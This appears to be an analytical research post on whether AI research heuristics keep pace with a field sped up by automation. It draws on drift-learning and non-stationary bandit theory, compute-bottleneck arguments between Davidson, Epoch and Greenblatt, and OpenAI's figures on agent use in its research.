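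A better score on a fixed task also doesn't make existing heuristics obsolete. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. As scores improved, models moved from tuning known recipes to combining known parts, as the experts did in 72% of their submissions. No expert submission was wholly new either, so 40 chip-hours may be too few to invent anything. Still, the measured gains look more like the result of using existing heuristics well than of overturning them. Combining known parts can also shift a field's baseline, as the adoption of Muon did, but I expect *e* to have risen by less than the multiplier.

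The number of outcomes per regime depends heavily on which trend *e* follows. If *e* doubled every 3.0 months, it would rise from 1/2,400 to 1/150 in a year, and the laboratory with 50 outcomes a month would drop from 1,200 outcomes per regime to about 140. If *e* doubled every 14.6 months, like the final scores, the laboratory would still have about 870 after a year. Nobody has measured whether *e* follows either trend.

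### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats research effort as taste times experiment throughput, so doubling either one has the same effect on progress. But they affect outcomes per regime differently, because throughput raises *f* and taste raises *e*.

The model measures an AI's taste by its position among human researchers. That position rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and each standard deviation makes the chosen experiments about one and a half times as valuable. AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the laboratory's taste is the average over whoever remains. That average rises slowly at first, because AI displaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

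According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, early TasteVal results led Eli Lifland to raise his estimate of the slope of AI taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over the median researcher from 3.7 times to 4 times. Kokotajlo kept his slope estimate at 3.

In the model, difficulty is *S^β*, where *S* is software efficiency and *β* sets how fast difficulty grows. If taste grows faster than *S^β*, each experiment moves the field further than the one before. The forecasters call this condition a taste-only singularity, because progress then keeps accelerating without more programmers or chips. If a regime ends whenever software improves by a fixed percentage, the same condition determines whether *e* rises. A field that meets this condition gets fewer outcomes from each successive regime.

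In December 2025, 38% of Lifland's simulations met the condition. In his median case, when only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the last. If experiments run at a constant rate, each step takes 20% more experiments, so *e* would fall from 1/2,400 to 1/2,880.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their own rate into the model, keeping Kokotajlo's other settings. On TasteVal, taste has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index since December 2025, whereas his settings implied a doubling about every 8 points. With their rate, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call these naive extrapolations, and the calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve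 equally fast.

The model has no term for taste going out of date, so as long as effective compute grows, an AI's taste can only rise, however quickly the field moves. This is partly defensible, because the forecasters estimated the slope from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various measures. The field was moving while those systems improved, so the estimate may already include some losses from expired heuristics, but only at the old drift rate. The August version adds the time needed to train a model before new software improvements take effect. This slows the forecast somewhat, but a model's taste still does not decline while the next one trains. The omission matters most in the simulations where taste improves fastest, because there each regime leaves the least data for renewing it.

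## How accurate a heuristic can be at a given ratio

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often one kind of change, such as a new way of filtering the training text, improves a model's score. It can calculate what share of its past experiments with that kind of change succeeded. Including older experiments makes the sample larger but adds results from when the field was different. The drift per outcome determines how far back the laboratory should look and how accurate its heuristic can be.

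### How many outcomes to keep

A heuristic based on the last *n* outcomes has two sources of error. One is chance, since a small sample can easily contain an unusual number of successes. This sampling error is about *c*/√*n*, where the constant *c* is larger when results are noisier or when the heuristic has to distinguish more possibilities. If the true success rate is near 50%, the observed rate falls within about 1/√*n* of it 19 times out of 20, so *c* is about 1 in that case.

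The other source is staleness. Let Δ be the drift per outcome, which here means how far the true success rate moves between one outcome and the next. Over *n* outcomes it can move by as much as Δ*n*. Adding the two gives

*total error ≈ c/√n + Δn*

| Outcomes used | Sampling error | Total error if Δ = 0.001 | Total error if Δ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
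| 63 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.31 | over 1 |

The best window is the one where an extra outcome adds as much staleness as it removes in sampling error. One more outcome adds Δ to the first and takes about *c*/(2*n*^(3/2)) off the second. Setting these equal gives

*n\* = (c/2Δ)^(2/3)*

and putting that window back into the total gives

*smallest error ≈ 1.89 × c^(2/3) × Δ^(1/3)*

At Δ = 0.001, where the success rate changes by 0.1 percentage points per outcome, the best window is 63 outcomes and the error is 19 percentage points. At Δ = 0.008, the best window is 16 outcomes and the error is 38 percentage points. The error therefore doubles when there are one-eighth as many outcomes per unit of drift.

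The formula slightly overstates the error when drift is steady and in one direction, because the average outcome in the window is half as old as the oldest. Halving the staleness term changes the best windows to 100 and 25 outcomes and the errors to 0.15 and 0.30, so the error still doubles.

### What the cube root implies

Because the error is proportional to the cube root of Δ, moderate changes in the ratio have small effects. If a field changes six times as fast but runs experiments only three times as fast, drift per outcome doubles and the error rises by 26%. A tenfold increase in drift per outcome makes the error 2.15 times as large.

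Because error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the ratio, a laboratory needs eight times as many outcomes for the same amount of change to halve its error. In a field that never changed, it would need four times as many.

How small the error must be depends on how much the success rates being compared differ. An error of 0.19 is small enough to distinguish a kind of change that works 80% of the time from one that works 20% of the time, but not 60% from 50%. Reducing the error to 0.10 requires a drift per outcome of about 0.00015, nearly seven times lower than 0.001. Reducing it to 0.05 requires a drift 54 times lower than 0.001. If the easy gains come first and the remaining options differ by less, a ratio that was once sufficient will no longer be enough.

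The laboratory also has to shorten its window when the drift increases. If it kept using 63 outcomes at Δ = 0.008, its error would be 0.63 instead of 0.38. Researchers who keep relying on as many past experiments as before would therefore see their error grow by more than the cube root of the increase in drift.

As in the rescaling argument, calendar time drops out. With *D* as the drift rate per month, Δ = *D*/*F*, and

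*smallest error ≈ 1.89 × c^(2/3) × (D/F)^(1/3)*

A laboratory that runs ten experiments of this kind a month while the success rate changes by one percentage point a month has Δ = 0.001, and so does one that runs 100 a month while the rate changes by ten points. For both, the best window is 63 outcomes and the error is 0.19. That window covers about six months of records at the first laboratory and 19 days at the second.

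### When the rules change all at once

Abrupt change follows a different law. Suppose a regime lasts for *R* outcomes, nothing drifts within it, and the laboratory discards its old records the moment the regime ends. After *i* outcomes in the new regime its error is about *c*/√*i*. Averaged over the whole regime, that comes to

*average error ≈ 2c/√R*

With *c* = 1, a regime of 1,200 outcomes gives an average error of 0.058, and one of 600 gives 0.082. Halving the outcomes per regime raises the error by 41%, compared with 26% under gradual drift, and cutting them to an eighth makes the error 2.8 times as large. The error is concentrated at the start of a regime, with the first 100 of 1,200 outcomes accounting for 29% of the total.

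Internal drift limits how far running more experiments can reduce either kind of error. In the model with two causes of expiry, the laboratory's own discoveries kept outcomes per regime below 2,400 however many experiments it ran, so the average error could not fall below about 0.041. If gradual drift is 0.001 per outcome and half of it comes from the laboratory's own experiments, running more of them can at best reduce Δ to 0.0005 and the error from 0.19 to 0.15.

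In practice, the end of a regime has to be inferred from the results. Drift detectors, programs that monitor a stream of results for change, usually compare two windows of results and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which evaluates such methods, large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid drift, while small windows catch sudden drift better but may miss gradual change.

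*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) tests this problem in simulations where rewards drifted in cycles of unknown length and the best option also changed permanently. A long fixed window was safe but slow to adopt the new best option, while a short one was fast but mistook the cyclical drift for a lasting change in one of 30 runs. A method that ran windows of four different lengths side by side made no such mistake and adopted the new option 27% faster, on average, than the long window.

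### Theorems on drifting targets

The formulas so far are rough sums of two errors. Learning theorists have proved that the same kind of trade-off limits any method, at least in the worst case.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a learner that receives random cases one at a time, predicts yes or no for each, and then sees the right answer. A hidden rule determines the right answers, and between consecutive cases it may change its answer on at most a share Δ of all cases. The rule always comes from a fixed class, whose complexity *k* is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

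In earlier work, David Helmbold and Philip Long showed that if a learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a suitable number of recent cases, its error under constant drift is about √(*k*Δ), times a slowly growing logarithmic factor that Long later removed. They also proved that for some classes of rules, including those that divide cases with a flat plane, no method can guarantee an error of a lower order than √(*k*Δ).

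The result is a square root rather than a cube root because the answers contain no noise. One right answer is enough to eliminate a wrong rule, so the sampling error falls roughly as *k*/*n* instead of √(*k*/*n*). Balancing *k*/*n* against Δ*n* gives an error of about 2√(*k*Δ). With *k* = 1, that is 0.063 at Δ = 0.001 and 0.18 at Δ = 0.008. Errors are smaller when outcomes are free of noise, but they depend more strongly on the ratio. Results in AI research are noisy, so the cube root is probably the better guide. A laboratory can reduce the noise by repeating runs, but each repeat uses computing power that could have produced a new outcome.

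Hanneke and colleagues removed the earlier method's need to know the size of every change in advance. Their method takes the longest stretch of recent cases that some rule in the class fits with only a few mistakes, and predicts with that rule. Its error matches the earlier method's, apart from logarithmic factors, and it works even if the drift speeds up and slows down.

They also showed that a learner can keep improving indefinitely if total drift grows more slowly than the number of cases, because drift per outcome then tends towards zero and so does the learner's share of mistakes. For rules that divide a circle with a straight line, they proved that only this condition guarantees indefinite improvement. In a field where feedback and change accelerate equally, drift per outcome is constant. The accuracy of its heuristics therefore levels off, much as the stock of taste does, and a learner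 that observes outcomes for years longer only maintains that accuracy.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that, for one well-behaved class of rules, a learner that chooses which answers to look up can keep about the same accuracy with only a fraction of them, roughly √(*k*Δ) apart from logarithmic factors. It looks up the cases close to the boundary of its current rule. A researcher who skips experiments with predictable results saves effort in a similar way, although research outcomes are much less regular than the points in this result, which are spread evenly over a sphere.

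### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

When the data are noisy, the error again follows a cube root. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers a learner whose data need not fit any rule in the class perfectly. Using the last *n* outcomes gives a sampling error of order √(*k*/*n*) and a drift error of order *n*Δ, so the best window gives an error of order (*k*Δ)^(1/3), which is the formula above with *c* equal to √*k*. Earlier theorists had proved that no method can improve on that order when all one knows is a limit on the drift per step.

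The earlier methods had to know Δ to choose the window, which a research laboratory never does. Estimating it directly is also hard, because the field may have moved by the time the next outcome arrives. Mazzetto and Upfal get round this by comparing windows with each other:

1. Start with the most recent outcome alone.
2. Compare what the last *n* outcomes imply with what the last 2*n* imply.
3. If the difference is small enough for chance to explain, double the window and compare again.
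4. If it is larger, stop and use the current window.

With high probability, the error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window would have given, apart from a very slowly growing extra term. The constants in the proof are large (the sampling error is multiplied by 21), so the theorem describes how the error scales but does not guarantee a particular accuracy. A laboratory could still apply the same procedure informally by checking whether the last 50 experiments support the same conclusions as the last 100.

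The method can also do better than the cube root. If the drift someone allowed for never happens, the method keeps doubling its window until it has used all the data, and its error shrinks as the full sample grows. Mazzetto and Upfal also construct a case in which the rule changes by exactly Δ at every step but switches back and forth, so it is never more than Δ from where it is now. Methods that assume the changes add up keep only a short window and guarantee an error of order Δ^(1/3), or about 0.1 at Δ = 0.001. The adaptive method can use the whole record, and its guarantee approaches order Δ as outcomes accumulate. A heuristic's accuracy is limited by how far the field has moved from where it was when the outcomes were recorded, and that distance can stay small even if the field changes constantly.

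### When only the chosen experiments give results

In these theorems the learner sees the right answer whatever it predicts. A researcher sees only the results of experiments that someone ran, and a method that everyone has dropped produces no evidence about whether it would work now. Theorists call learning under this limit a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler repeatedly chooses one of *K* machines and sees only that machine's payout. The gambler's regret is how much less they win in total than someone who always knew which machine was currently best.

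Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average payouts change in any pattern, as long as the total movement over *T* rounds stays within a budget *V*. They proved that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee grows as (*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), give or take a factor that is logarithmic in *K*. Dividing by *T* gives the loss per round:

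*loss per outcome ≈ (K × V/T)^(1/3)*

*V/T* is the average drift per outcome, so the loss again grows as a cube root, this time of the drift times the number of options. Multiplying either one by eight doubles the loss.

The proof uses an example that is as hard as possible for the gambler. It divides the rounds into periods of *B* rounds, and in each period one machine, picked at random, pays slightly better than the rest. If its advantage is about 1/√*B*, the period ends before the gambler can reliably identify it, and the gambler loses about 1/√*B* per round. Shorter periods increase this loss but require larger and more frequent changes. The budget allows periods no shorter than about (*T/V*)^(2/3) rounds, the same power as in the best window. For a given total amount of change, the gambler loses most from a long series of shifts that are each too small to recognise in time.

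Large and rare changes are easier to handle. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study payouts that stay constant between sudden breaks. The bound they quote for an existing method gives a loss per outcome of order √(*K/R*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *R* is the average number of rounds between breaks. This loss falls with the square root of *R*, as 2*c*/√*R* does. They also prove that a gambler who does as well as possible when nothing changes must do badly when something does. Such a gambler almost stops trying the machines that look worse, so it takes a long time to notice when one of them improves. A laboratory that optimised its choice of experiments for stable conditions would have the same weakness.

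Besbes and colleagues reached their bound with the simplest method of forgetting, which discards everything it has learned at regular intervals and starts again. With ten machines and a drift of 0.001 per round, it restarts about every 285 rounds. In simulations with two machines and a fixed budget, regret grew as *T* to the power 0.70, close to the predicted two-thirds. When the budget grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, regret grew in proportion too, so the gambler's average loss per round no longer fell as play continued.

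Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that regular resets, a sliding window and gradual discounting of old results all achieve the best possible order of regret under such a budget. The equation for the stock of taste uses discounting, and choosing it over the other two methods should not affect how accuracy scales with the ratio. Wei and Srivastava also adapted all three methods to payouts with occasional extreme values while keeping the guarantees, which is useful if a few experiments produce most of the gains.

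### The delay that more experiments cannot shorten

The earlier example of a two-month delay showed that calendar time still matters when outcomes arrive late. The cost in accuracy is easy to add. If results take τ months to reach whoever chooses the next experiment, the field has moved by up to *D* × τ before the newest result is available. Every outcome in the window is older by that amount, so the total becomes

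*smallest error ≈ 1.89 × c^(2/3) × (D/F)^(1/3) + D × τ*

The last term does not contain *F*. Take the laboratory with ten outcomes a month and a drift of one percentage point a month, and give it a delay of two months:

| Case | Error from sampling and drift | Error from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Drift and feedback both 10 times faster | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
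| Drift 10 times, feedback 80 times faster | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Drift, feedback and delivery all 10 times faster | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Speeding up feedback and drift equally keeps the heuristic as accurate as before only if delays shrink too, here from two months to about six days. If they don't, the heuristic becomes less accurate, and running eight times as many experiments on top of the speedup only partly makes up the difference. Delays matter most for slow lessons, such as those about which project to choose or about the largest training runs.

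After each abrupt change in the environment, a learner with delayed feedback relies on outdated results until new ones arrive. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) studies this problem in recommendation systems, where a company may wait a long time to learn whether a customer finished a book. It shows that for a method that waits for the final result, the regret bound includes the delay multiplied by the number of stable periods. If each stable period lasts only as long as the delay, every result is obsolete when it arrives and the learner can learn nothing from it. A laboratory with a two-month delay would be in this position if each research regime lasted two months, however many experiments it ran.

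One remedy is to use quick intermediate signals. A download is visible at once, and the chance that someone who downloads a book goes on to read it may stay constant even while the popularity of books changes. The learner can then track popularity with a short window of recent downloads and estimate the chance that a download leads to reading from its entire history. It has to wait for reading data once, to learn that chance, instead of after every change in popularity.

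Vernade and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 8,000 rounds with three abrupt changes and delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. Their method beat every competitor that wasn't given information about the changes. At long delays, even a competitor given the exact time of each change kept losing at a steady rate, because it used only final results and not the signals. In a separate test without delays, a window of 800 rounds worked best. A window of 400 was too short for the method to settle on good choices, and one of 2,000 mixed data from before and after a change.

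AI researchers already use such signals when they predict a final result from a model's score early in a run or in a small version of a large experiment. This shortens τ a great deal, provided the link between early and final results is stable. In the simulation, the method kept its lead when the link failed in a small share of rounds, but when it failed in half of them no method solved the problem. In a simpler test with no changes or delays, a link that failed 30% of the time and pointed to the wrong choice was enough to make the method fail, while a standard method that used only the final results still learned. The link can also fail in research, because a change of scale that alters which methods work can also alter what small experiments imply about large ones. The quick signals then mislead researchers when they depend on them most.

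### How far the assumptions hold

Some drift has a direction that the learner can predict, which the term Δ*n* does not account for. If dropout helps a little less each time developers train on more data, a researcher can follow the trend and correct old results instead of discarding them. Mazzetto and Upfal mention a 1997 method by Yoav Freund and Yishay Mansour for the special case of rapid change in a constant direction. Extrapolating this way would allow longer windows and smaller errors than the cube root predicts, until the trend changed.

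The main results also assume independent outcomes. Correlated outcomes contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so *n* and *F* should count effective outcomes, which may be far fewer than the experiments run. The theorems also describe the worst case, and a real field may drift in a way that is easier to follow. Nobody has measured *c* or Δ for AI research, so the exponents are more useful than the errors of 0.19 and 0.38.

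The assumption of a fixed class of possible rules fits research least, because new architectures and training methods add options that nobody could have had a heuristic about. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) relaxes this assumption for a simpler task, estimating how often each item on a list occurs. Earlier adaptive methods needed a fixed list whose length was known in advance, so they could not handle an online shop that keeps adding products. Mazzetto's method lets the list change over time or be infinite. Its sampling error depends on how widely the outcomes are spread over the items, so a long list adds little error if a few items account for most of the data.

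This covers new items on a list but not new kinds of rule, so it solves only part of the problem. With *k* equally common items, the error is of order (*k*Δ)^(1/3), so *k*Δ is the quantity to watch as a field grows. If AI agents run eight times as many experiments but spread them over eight times as many kinds of method, while the field changes at the same monthly rate, *k* rises eightfold and Δ falls eightfold, so the laboratory's heuristics are no more accurate than before.

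## Whether compute lets experiments multiply as fast as the field changes

A laboratory whose field speeds up sixfold needs six times as many outcomes a month to keep its heuristics as accurate as they were. AI agents can write the code for those experiments, but somebody still has to provide the chips. The number of experiments a laboratory can run each month is a simple division:

*F = C / m*

Experiment compute, *C*, is the computing power available for experiments each month, and *m* is the amount one experiment uses. A laboratory with 1,000 chips has about 730,000 chip-hours a month. That is enough for about 11,000 experiments of 65 chip-hours, the average in Wang and colleagues' records, or seven experiments of 100,000 chip-hours.

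### The growth condition

*C* grows when the laboratory gets more chips. *m* falls when better methods reach the same result with less computing, and rises when researchers need larger experiments to learn anything they can use. Over a year, the feedback rate therefore changes by a factor of

*a = (growth in compute × gain in efficiency) / growth in experiment size*

Size here means the computing power an experiment would have needed with last year's methods. Feedback keeps up with the field if *a* is at least *s*, the factor by which the drift rate rises over the same year.

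Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that allow a rough calculation. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from 3 times to 10 times, and the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. With 4.5 for the last figure, the number of experiments changes each year by these factors:

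| Kind of experiment | If efficiency triples | If efficiency rises 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at the same capability every year | 9.9 | 33 |
| Grows with the square root of the largest training run | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Stays at 1% of the largest training run | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Small experiments easily meet the condition, since the field could be changing almost ten times as fast after one year and feedback would still keep pace. Near-frontier experiments fail it even if the field does not speed up at all, because a laboratory that can run 100 of them a month now could run about 39 a month in three years. Better methods don't help, because developers use them to get more out of the largest run rather than to shrink it, so an experiment that uses 1% of that run's compute still takes as many chips.

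These are world totals and long-run trends, and data on training runs since 2024 are scarce. The decline also has to stop eventually. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If the final runs kept growing faster than the total by the same margin, they would use all of it in a little over seven years. Efficiency may also improve more slowly at small scale. Another estimate they cite, for pretraining, is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, which would cut the table's first figure from 9.9 to about 5.

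A laboratory that already uses 90% of its research compute for experiments could increase that compute by at most 11% by giving up final runs, and it could do this only once. Its own agents run on the same chips and could take up more compute than this would free. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share rose from 0.1% to 10%, which is a guess, another tenfold rise would leave no chips for experiments.

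### The argument that compute is the bottleneck

Suppose a company could add any number of AI researchers but no chips. Economists often describe such cases with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", in which two inputs can replace each other only imperfectly. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, and with labour, compute and pace all set to 1 today, it is

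*pace of progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

The number ρ (rho) sets how well labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of (labour × compute), so with compute fixed, 100 times the labour always gives ten times the pace. If ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 at ρ = −0.4.

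| Labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that AI research could not keep accelerating through better software alone. It admitted that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 there, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that elasticity, when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, factories increase the ratio of machines to labour by only 0.7%. Epoch concluded that even this degree of dependence between the inputs would stop the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson says that economists'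 estimates of ρ generally range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the pace of progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's.

### A shortage of chips also slows the field

These ceilings have an unexpected benefit for research taste. If a laboratory's field changes because of its own experiments, a shortage of chips limits the change as well as the feedback. A laboratory that wants to run six times as many experiments but has chips for only twice as many will also make discoveries only about twice as fast.

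More labour can still lower outcomes per regime if it makes each experiment move the field further. In the worst case, the number of experiments stays fixed and all the extra speed comes from choosing and interpreting them better. With 100 times the labour and ρ = −0.4, the field changes 3.9 times as fast, so a laboratory that had 1,200 outcomes per regime now has about 310. At ρ = −0.2 it has 200, and at ρ = 0 it has 120. When ρ is negative, the pace of change has a ceiling, so outcomes per regime have a floor. However many researchers the laboratory adds, it keeps at least 210 outcomes per regime at ρ = −0.4 and about 38 at ρ = −0.2, while at ρ = 0 there is no floor. A tighter compute bottleneck therefore gives less reason to worry that heuristics will run out of data.

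This kind of floor covers only change caused by the laboratory's own experiments. In the earlier model with two causes of expiry, a laboratory starts with 50 outcomes a month and regimes of 24 months, or 1,200 outcomes per regime, and then doubles its experiments. If outside change continues at the same rate, regimes shorten to 16 months and contain 1,600 outcomes. If outside change becomes six times as fast, regimes shorten to six months and contain 600 outcomes.

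### Davidson's replies to Epoch

Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He notes that the economic estimates come from data in which the mix of labour and machines varied about twofold, while automation could multiply labour by many thousands. Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms need time to redesign production around a newly abundant input, and suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks. He also finds the low ceilings implausible. He doubts that an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the process.

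His other reasons affect outcomes per regime in different ways. One is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This raises the feedback rate, so the faster change comes with more data. Stopping failed runs early also raises the feedback rate, provided researchers still learn something from the partial results.

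Another is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median. If all of that gain came from better choices, 1,200 outcomes per regime would fall to 200. If half of it (a factor of about 2.4) came from running more experiments on the same chips, there would be about 490. The survey did not separate the two, so it supports Davidson's case for a faster field but doesn't show how the ratio would change.

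Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as chips, could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He said he could easily change his mind.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the CES argument also supports false conclusions. His example is a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a typical employee. With ρ at −0.4, the argument implies that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in Bob's world only a few times over, yet today's companies are obviously much more than a few times as fast as Bob. The same objection applies in reverse to a company with today's staff but only an abacus for compute.

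Greenblatt also made a historical argument. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research had varied by three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but neither seems to have happened.

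Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple version, but he thought the argument holds up better if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than compute. A laboratory's supply of those is 100 times its total compute divided by the compute of its largest run. Both have grown enormously, so their ratio has changed much less than either. He disagreed about Bob and the abacus because one input would plainly be a hard bottleneck in those worlds, whereas today's companies spend heavily on both.

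Greenblatt's last example was a company with all of OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think at a tenth of human speed and whose best members are about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expected this company to be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the benefit of better staff to end exactly at the level of today's researchers. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a fatal one. A defender of that version could reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers keep asking for more.

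A more direct test looks at how companies split their budgets when prices change. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results of one such test, by their co-authors Whitfill and Wu, as inconclusive. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the second input, alongside labour, is compute or near-frontier experiments. Compute became much cheaper over the decade to 2024, yet companies did not shift their spending towards staff, as they would have done if cheap compute had left them short of people. With compute as the second input, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling. Near-frontier experiments, however, became more expensive, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on compute. With these experiments as the second input, the elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but within the margin of error of zero.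 At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

The data cover only four companies, and the research compute figures are guesses based on a single year's ratio at OpenAI. If the estimate of 2.58 is right, a laboratory with a fixed number of experiments could keep speeding up the field, and its outcomes per regime could fall without limit. If the estimate of zero is right, adding a million AI researchers would change neither the field's pace nor the laboratory's outcomes per regime.

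### Whether researchers need near-frontier experiments

Davidson argued that more efficient software lets researchers run more small experiments. A sceptic could accept this but object that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number is fixed. Davidson replied that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. He also noted that the number of near-frontier experiments had already been shrinking for a decade. If they were a bottleneck, he argued, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it had not.

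The note called the fall significant, though Davidson conceded in the comments that there might have been no fall. Another commenter thought the history also fitted the sceptic's view. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still use half its training compute to run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size. Each experiment became more expensive, and companies paid the higher price.

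Suppose Davidson is right about the fall, and the supply of near-frontier experiments dropped by a third while the field kept changing at the same speed. Laboratories then had a third fewer near-frontier outcomes for each unit of change, so drift per outcome rose by half. Because error grows with the cube root of drift per outcome, the error of heuristics built on those experiments alone would have risen by only about 14%. A record of overall progress could easily miss a loss of that size, so the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence that near-frontier experiments don't matter and better evidence that a field can keep progressing with fewer of them for a while.

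On the sceptic's view, automation leaves *a* at about 1 or slightly below for the experiments that matter. Discoveries then cannot come much faster, and the ratio stays roughly level unless the field changes for other reasons. On Davidson's view, researchers replace large experiments with many small ones, and discoveries speed up. Outcomes per regime then hold steady if one counts every experiment but fall if one counts only those at full size, so heuristics about large models would increasingly rest on extrapolation.

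### Changes that do not wait for the laboratory's chips

Larger training runs can change which methods work even if no experiment has found anything new. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals *T* (training compute) multiplied by the smaller of *T* and *A* (algorithmic efficiency). If *A* is 4 and *T* is 2, capability is 4, and a better algorithm adds nothing. Doubling *T* raises capability to 16, because there is now enough compute to use the existing algorithm fully.

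If real research resembles this formula, a company can accumulate improvements that become useful only when a new data centre opens. Several heuristics may then stop working at once, even if the company ran few experiments that month. A long shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale partly because they expected to keep scaling up. If compute stayed fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, and would learn more of what they need to know from small experiments.

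If one company can only double its experiments while a competitor with more chips increases its own tenfold, the first company's heuristics go out of date partly at the competitor's pace. A compute shortage that affects every company equally lowers the ratio of feedback to drift less than a shortage at one company, because it also slows the drift.

Some training runs also take a long time no matter how many chips a laboratory has, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Extra chips can process more text in each step, but beyond some point that saves little time. If a laboratory needs a three-month run to learn something, it can therefore finish only one round in a four-month regime, and extra chips only let it do more runs at once.

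One commenter on Davidson's note made a related point by imagining an absurdly fast computer that finishes almost any experiment within a nanosecond. To use it fully, researchers would also have to interpret each result and set up the next experiment within a nanosecond. Faster hardware shortens a chain of experiments only as far as the people or agents running them can keep up. Speeding up the work between experiments is one way AI labour clearly adds feedback.

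### What OpenAI has measured

In its September report, OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear from the data how much of the increase came from agents. The count also doesn't account for the size of experiments. If researchers halved the average size, they could run twice as many on the same chips, but they might get less near-frontier feedback.

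By mid-August, the research organisation was also using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every workday of human labour. As late as May, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Several agents can run at once, and their use for monitoring training runs had grown notably. An agent that monitors a run for eight hours adds a workday to the total without adding an experiment.

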